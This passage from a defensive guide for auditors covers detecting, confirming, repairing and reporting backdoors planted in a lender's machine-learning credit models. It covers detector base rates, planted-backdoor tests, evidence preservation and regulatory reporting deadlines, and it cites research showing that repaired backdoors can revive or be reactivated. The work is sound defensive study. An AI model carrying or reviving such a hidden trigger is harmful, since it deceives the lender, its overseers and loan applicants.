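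The method needs only queries and doesn't require the auditor to detect anything, so the undetectability theorems don't rule it out. Kaneko considers it the natural response when auditors can't get representative examples of a trigger. For loans, however, the condition is hard to meet. Repayment may depend on combinations of fields, and adding random values to an application can produce a negative income or a loan purpose that doesn't exist. If repayment were close to a weighted sum, the lender could use a scorecard instead.

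Further training on clean data is a simpler option, but it is unreliable. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, it weakened their backdoor more in some cases than in others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that the usual training method doesn't change it at all. A lender might at least notice this, because training on new data would change an ordinary network's parameters.

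The safest course for a lender that has the data is to train a new model from scratch, using checked data and its own random numbers. This removes a backdoor planted through the old model's weights, code or random numbers, even one no auditor could have found. A bank that depends on a vendor's model may not have the data, and would then have to rely on adding noise, limiting what the model can approve, or switching vendors.

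## Interpreting results and acting on a finding

When backdoors are rare, even a fairly good detector raises more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a bank tests 200 models, two of which have backdoors. Its detector catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average it raises 1.6 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, so about 14% of its alarms are correct. A model that passes still has about a 0.2% chance of containing a backdoor, because 0.4 of the 188.5 models that pass are backdoored.

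The starting rate of 1% is invented. Nobody knows the real rate, so auditors should show how much the answer depends on it.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a model that passes has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |

The calculation is easier with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.80/0.05, or 16. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, a 14% chance. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. A weak detector changes the odds much less. In the TrojAI tests, the best method for checking models that detect hackers' control traffic found an estimated 19% of backdoors at the same false-alarm rate. A pass from that detector would lower a 1% chance only to 0.85%.

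The starting rate should also depend on the model. A backdoor is much more likely in a model whose live file was replaced without approval than in one whose hash matches a signed manifest. The auditors should write down their estimate before they see the test result, or they may adjust it to fit.

A 14% chance justifies an investigation. At the invented lender, a 14% chance of losing $195,000 a month is an expected loss of about $27,000 a month. But a 14% chance is too low to justify accusing an engineer or writing to customers.

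### Measuring error rates with planted backdoors

To measure its detector's error rates, the lender can plant backdoors in copies of its own model. One team trains the copies on checked data and plants the triggers. Another team, which doesn't know which copies have backdoors, runs the search. Suppose the lender trains 160 copies and gets these results from a search of every three-field combination:

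| Copies | Flagged by the search |
|---|---|
| 20 with fixed values in three fields | 18 |
| 20 with amounts added to three fields | 11 |
| 20 with fixed values in five fields | 4 |
| 100 clean | 5 |

At 25 seconds each, training takes 67 minutes. At 27 minutes each, the searches take three days.

The search found 33 of 60 backdoors, or 55%, but that rate depends on how many of each kind the team chose to plant, so the lender should report each kind separately. It should also check that every planted backdoor works, because a trigger that the model never learned would unfairly count as a miss.

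Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Finding 18 of 20 is consistent with an actual detection rate anywhere from 68% to 99%, and five false alarms in 100 are consistent with an actual false-alarm rate from 1.6% to 11%. With a starting rate of 1%, the chance that an alarm is right could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 38%. Training more clean copies is the cheapest way to narrow that range.

The test also covers only the triggers the planting team thought of. It creates 60 working backdoored models, which the lender should keep off its production network and delete afterwards, along with the poisoned tables.

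### Combining several tests

If an alarm from either of two tests multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 16, alarms from both multiply the odds by 256 only if the tests' errors are independent. Odds of 1 to 99 would then become 256 to 99, or a 72% chance of a backdoor. Independence means that a clean model that sets off a false alarm on one test is no more likely than any other clean model to set one off on the other. Likewise, a backdoored model that one test misses must be no more likely than any other backdoored model to be missed by the other.

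Different tests often make the same errors. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both use the network's internal representations, so a small group of unusual borrowers could trigger a false alarm in both. Suppose the second test still catches 80% of the backdoored models that the first one flagged, but also flags 40% of the clean ones instead of 5%. Its alarm then only doubles the odds of a backdoor, raising the chance from 14% to 24% instead of 72%. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, its alarm would leave the chance at 14%.

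Passing two tests is weaker evidence if both tend to miss the same backdoors. Two independent tests that each miss 20% of backdoors would together miss 4%. But if both look only for triggers in three fields, both could miss most wider triggers, such as one in eight fields. Checking training records against bank payments and searching the finished model for triggers are more likely to make different mistakes, because they examine different evidence. The lender can measure the overlap by running both on the same copies with planted backdoors and counting how often both are wrong on the same copy.

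Auditors who run many tests and investigate every alarm will also investigate many clean models. If ten independent tests each flag 5% of clean models, about 40% of clean models will fail at least one. Auditors should decide before testing which results, or combinations of results, will start an investigation.

### From an alarm to a confirmed finding

The auditors' first job after an alarm is to preserve the evidence. They copy the model from every production server, along with the preparation code, approval threshold, training table, manifests, decision log and access logs. They hash each copy and store it where nobody under suspicion can change it. They also suspend scheduled retraining and automatic deletion, which could destroy evidence. They should finish copying before anyone restarts a server, because a restart could erase a change that exists only in memory. Until they have secured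 the evidence, as few people as possible should know about the alarm.

Next, someone who didn't run the original test tries to reproduce the effect on an offline copy of the model, using new applications. New ones are needed because a search of 82 million combinations will find some that worked by chance on the few applications it tried. If adding the 42-month combination gets 190 of 200 new applications approved after the model had refused them, and 20 other equally rare combinations get almost none approved, the effect is real.

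The pattern may still be innocent. Suppose the lender took over loans from another firm whose software entered 42 whenever the term was missing and marked every loan as repaid when it closed the account for transfer. A model trained on those records could learn to favour 42-month loans without an attacker. The original contracts would show other terms, and the transfer records would explain the labels. But this wouldn't explain why the incomes all end in 37. The auditors should keep checking whether an explanation accounts for every part of the pattern, and what else would be true if it were correct.

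To find the responsible records, the auditors remove the 1,000 suspect records, retrain the model and try the trigger again. As a control, they separately retrain the model without 1,000 other repaid loans chosen at random. If approvals with the trigger fall from 95% to 2% without the suspect records but stay near 95% in the control, the suspect records caused the backdoor. If neither removal makes a difference, the auditors should examine the training code and the model file instead.

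The access logs may then show which account changed the records. The auditors should check everything else that account could alter, since someone who planted one trigger may have planted another. They also need to find out who was using the account, because the attacker may have stolen the password.

### Stopping the model

Once the auditors know the trigger, the lender can keep the model running and send matching applications to a loan officer. A tree model may have learned only the loan purpose and term from the trigger, so the rule should cover every 42-month home-repair loan. That would catch the 20 triggered applications and about eight legitimate ones a month. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 lists such "overlays" among the possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected, along with adjusting or redeveloping it. However, the rule won't stop a second trigger, and the attacker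 may notice that the known one has stopped working.

If the auditors don't know the whole trigger, or suspect that there are others, the lender needs a fallback.

| Fallback | Invented monthly cost at the lender | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | 25 more mistakes | If the attacker already had access when the lender trained it |
| Simple scorecard | 50 more mistakes | If the lender built it from the poisoned table |
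| Manual review | 3,333 staff hours, or about 21 full-time staff | If the attacker is one of the reviewers, or the reviewers are too rushed to check documents |

Restoring an earlier version is safe only if that version predates the compromise, and the most recent one often doesn't. If Jian Wu's alleged changes had gone into models that his firm retrained quarterly, seven successive versions could have come from the period when he had access. The lender should therefore restore a version from before the suspect's access began, even if the earliest change the auditors have found came later. It should also check the old file's hash and test the model with the known trigger. It needs to restore the old data-preparation code too, or the model may misread new inputs.

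A scorecard works as an emergency fallback only if the lender has built and tested it beforehand. Manual review takes 20 minutes an application and is hard to start at short notice, but the lender could use the scorecard for clear cases and have staff review the 1,000 most borderline ones. That would take 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

Stopping the model can cost almost as much as the backdoor. If half of the scorecard's extra mistakes are bad approvals and the lender loses 40% of each $15,000 loan, those 25 loans cost $150,000 a month, compared with $195,000 from the backdoor. But the backdoor's cost can rise suddenly if its owner sells the trigger to more people, while the scorecard's probably won't. For the loan model, it seems reasonable to block the known trigger and keep the model running during the few days of investigation. For the fraud model, one triggered transfer could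 cost $200,000 that the lender may not recover, so staff should review large transfers as soon as the alarm looks credible.

### Repairing or replacing the model

The lender can retrain from verified data or try to remove the backdoor from the existing model. Retraining a small loan model takes seconds or minutes, so most of the work is checking the data. The lender can correct the 1,000 records from the ledger, review the training code, choose new random numbers and train again. It should do the same for its pricing and credit-limit models if they use the same table.

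Repair makes more sense for a large language model or a vendor's model that the bank can't retrain from scratch, but it can leave a backdoor dormant when it seems to have gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested five repair methods on image classifiers. All five reduced the attack success rate to a very low level. But the backdoor quickly came back when the researchers trained each repaired model for five passes over 1,000 images, including a few with the trigger and the attacker's label. The average attack success rate rose to about 82% for one of the best methods, which was based on pruning, and about 85% for another, which was based on further training. Clean models given the same training didn't learn the backdoor.

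In one kind of repair, Min and colleagues trained the backdoored models on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels, and the attack success rate stayed low even after the extra training. They call this impractical because it requires knowing the trigger, but by this stage of an investigation the lender knows it and has 1,000 examples. The method still wouldn't remove a second trigger that nobody has found.

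An attacker may be able to revive a backdoor without retraining the repaired model. Min and colleagues also trained a program to make small changes to each image that reactivated the backdoor in a repaired model. An early version also fooled clean models, which suggests it was partly an ordinary evasion attack, so they added a penalty to discourage this. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites this attack and still starts from the premise that existing repairs don't fully eliminate backdoors. Neither paper's evidence comes from loan data, but many of *CatBack*'s attacks on tabular data also still worked after fine-pruning.

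Whichever option the lender chooses, it has to test that the behaviour has gone:

1. Add the trigger to 1,000 refused applications and compare the approval rate with that of a clean model. The rate needn't be zero, because a 42-month term may legitimately help a few applicants.
2. Repeat the test with parts of the trigger and with nearby values, such as a term of 41 months.
3. Run the whole search again, since the repair may have left another trigger in place.
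4. If the model is a repaired neural network, copy it and train the copy briefly on 991 ordinary applications and nine that have the trigger and a false label. Do the same with a clean model. If only the repaired model starts approving triggered applications again, part of the backdoor was still there.

The lender should keep the trigger as a permanent test for later versions, in case someone restores the poisoned table from a backup.

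### Past decisions and affected customers

If the backdoored model ran for nine months, it would have scored 90,000 applications, 180 of them with the trigger, and approved 171 of those, including 117 that it should have refused. Auditors can find the decisions that depended on the trigger by rerunning every past application through the old model with only the term changed.

Using the trigger doesn't prove dishonesty. One honest application in 125,000 matches all three values by chance, so there is about an even chance that at least one of the 180 came from an honest applicant. A broker may also have filled in the form without telling the customer. The lender should look at documents, payments and links between applicants before it accuses anyone or reports suspected fraud.

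A backdoor that causes refusals directly harms applicants. The lender should reassess those it refused and offer a new decision to anyone it should have approved. Any reasons it gave for refusing them may also have been wrong. If another model learned from the same false records, customers may also have paid too much or received too low a credit limit.

The lender should also correct the labels of any frauds that the review uncovers before it trains another model.

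### Reporting the incident

In the US, a bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred, according to Security Magazine's *Banks now required to report cyber incidents within 36 hours* (2021). The deadline was still in force in July 2026, when *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) compared it with the agencies' promise to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of the agencies' own data. That promise is in an unenforceable memo, so a bank might reasonably leave the backdoor's exact trigger out of its first notice.

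Under the rule, ABA Banking Journal (2021) reported, a computer-security incident has to cause actual harm to an information system or the information in it, and a bank must report one that has materially disrupted its operations or services, or is likely to. The lender's 1,000 altered records probably count as actual harm. But 13 bad loans a month might not count as a material disruption, as having to halt all lending would, so a quiet backdoor could fall outside the rule. A vendor must also tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that is likely to affect them materially for four hours or more.

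Listed companies must also disclose a material incident to the SEC within four business days of deciding that it is material. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes this duty as still in effect. Bank groups asked the SEC in June 2026 to drop it (Pape, 2026, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*).

A wider US rule is pending under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA. It would require companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. The final rule was still under White House review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027 and to cover financial services, with an exception for some incidents that companies have already reported to another agency, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final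 Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major incidents, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out how to classify them. The incident must affect critical services, which include financial services that need authorisation, and usually has to meet at least two further thresholds. One is that it affects more than 10% of the service's clients, and the lender's 0.2% is far below that. Another is a duration of more than 24 hours, which the backdoor exceeded by running for nine months. The losses could meet a third, for economic impact. Unauthorised changes that make data inaccurate also count as data losses.

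Under the regulation's recitals, malicious, unauthorised access to systems that support critical functions is always a major incident. It is less clear how this applies to an engineer who misused their permission to edit the table. The lender should therefore ask its lawyers in advance how to classify an insider attack.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines:

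| Report | Deadline | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours after becoming aware of it | How the firm discovered the incident |
| Intermediate | 72 hours after the initial report, even if nothing has changed | Techniques used and the effect on clients' finances |
| Final | One month after the latest intermediate report | Root causes, costs and losses |

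If a firm needs more than 24 hours to decide that an incident is major, the initial report is due four hours after that decision. Suppose a European bank gets an alarm on Monday and classifies the incident as major at 2 p.m. on Thursday. Its initial report is due by 6 p.m. that day. If the bank sends it at 6 p.m., the intermediate report is due by 6 p.m. on Sunday, because banks don't get the weekend extension that some other firms do. In the US, the 36-hour deadline for the same decision would be 2 a.m. on Saturday. Auditors should record when they learned each fact, so that the bank can show when each deadline began.

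EU governments want to simplify this reporting. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on October 21. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, they want each country to have its own entry point for reports, rather than a single one for the EU. The same article says talks will start once the European Parliament has its own position. For now, the existing deadlines apply.

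### Wording the audit opinion

No audit can establish that a model "is free of backdoors," so an audit opinion shouldn't say that it is. A useful opinion identifies the exact file and describes the auditors' access and the tests they ran. It also lists the kinds of attack those tests cover, how many planted backdoors of each kind the auditors found, and what nobody examined. The people who did the testing should write it. Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, a bank's internal auditors generally judge whether the bank validates its models rigorously rather than repeating the validation, so they could review the opinion before it goes to the board.

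For the lender's replacement model, the opinion might read:

> The auditors examined the loan model whose file hash is recorded in Appendix A. They copied the model from all four production servers and had access to its parameters, training table, training code, manifest and first month of decisions. They compared all 200,000 training records with the ledger, and 600 with contracts and bank payments. They retrained the model and reproduced its decisions. They also tried every combination of values in three fields, and reviewed 160 approvals that a separately trained model would have refused. To test the trigger search, a separate team planted backdoors in 60 copies of the model. The search found 18 of 20 that used fixed values in three fields, 11 of 20 that added amounts to three fields, and 4 of 20 that used fixed values in five fields. It also flagged 5 of 100 clean copies. The auditors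 found no backdoor, and the trigger found in the previous version has no measurable effect on this one. The search would probably miss a trigger that uses five or more fields, and could miss one that adds amounts to existing values. The auditors did not test for cryptographic backdoors, and did not examine the lender's fraud model or the credit bureau's data before it reached the lender. This opinion no longer applies if the lender changes the model file, the preparation code or the approval threshold.
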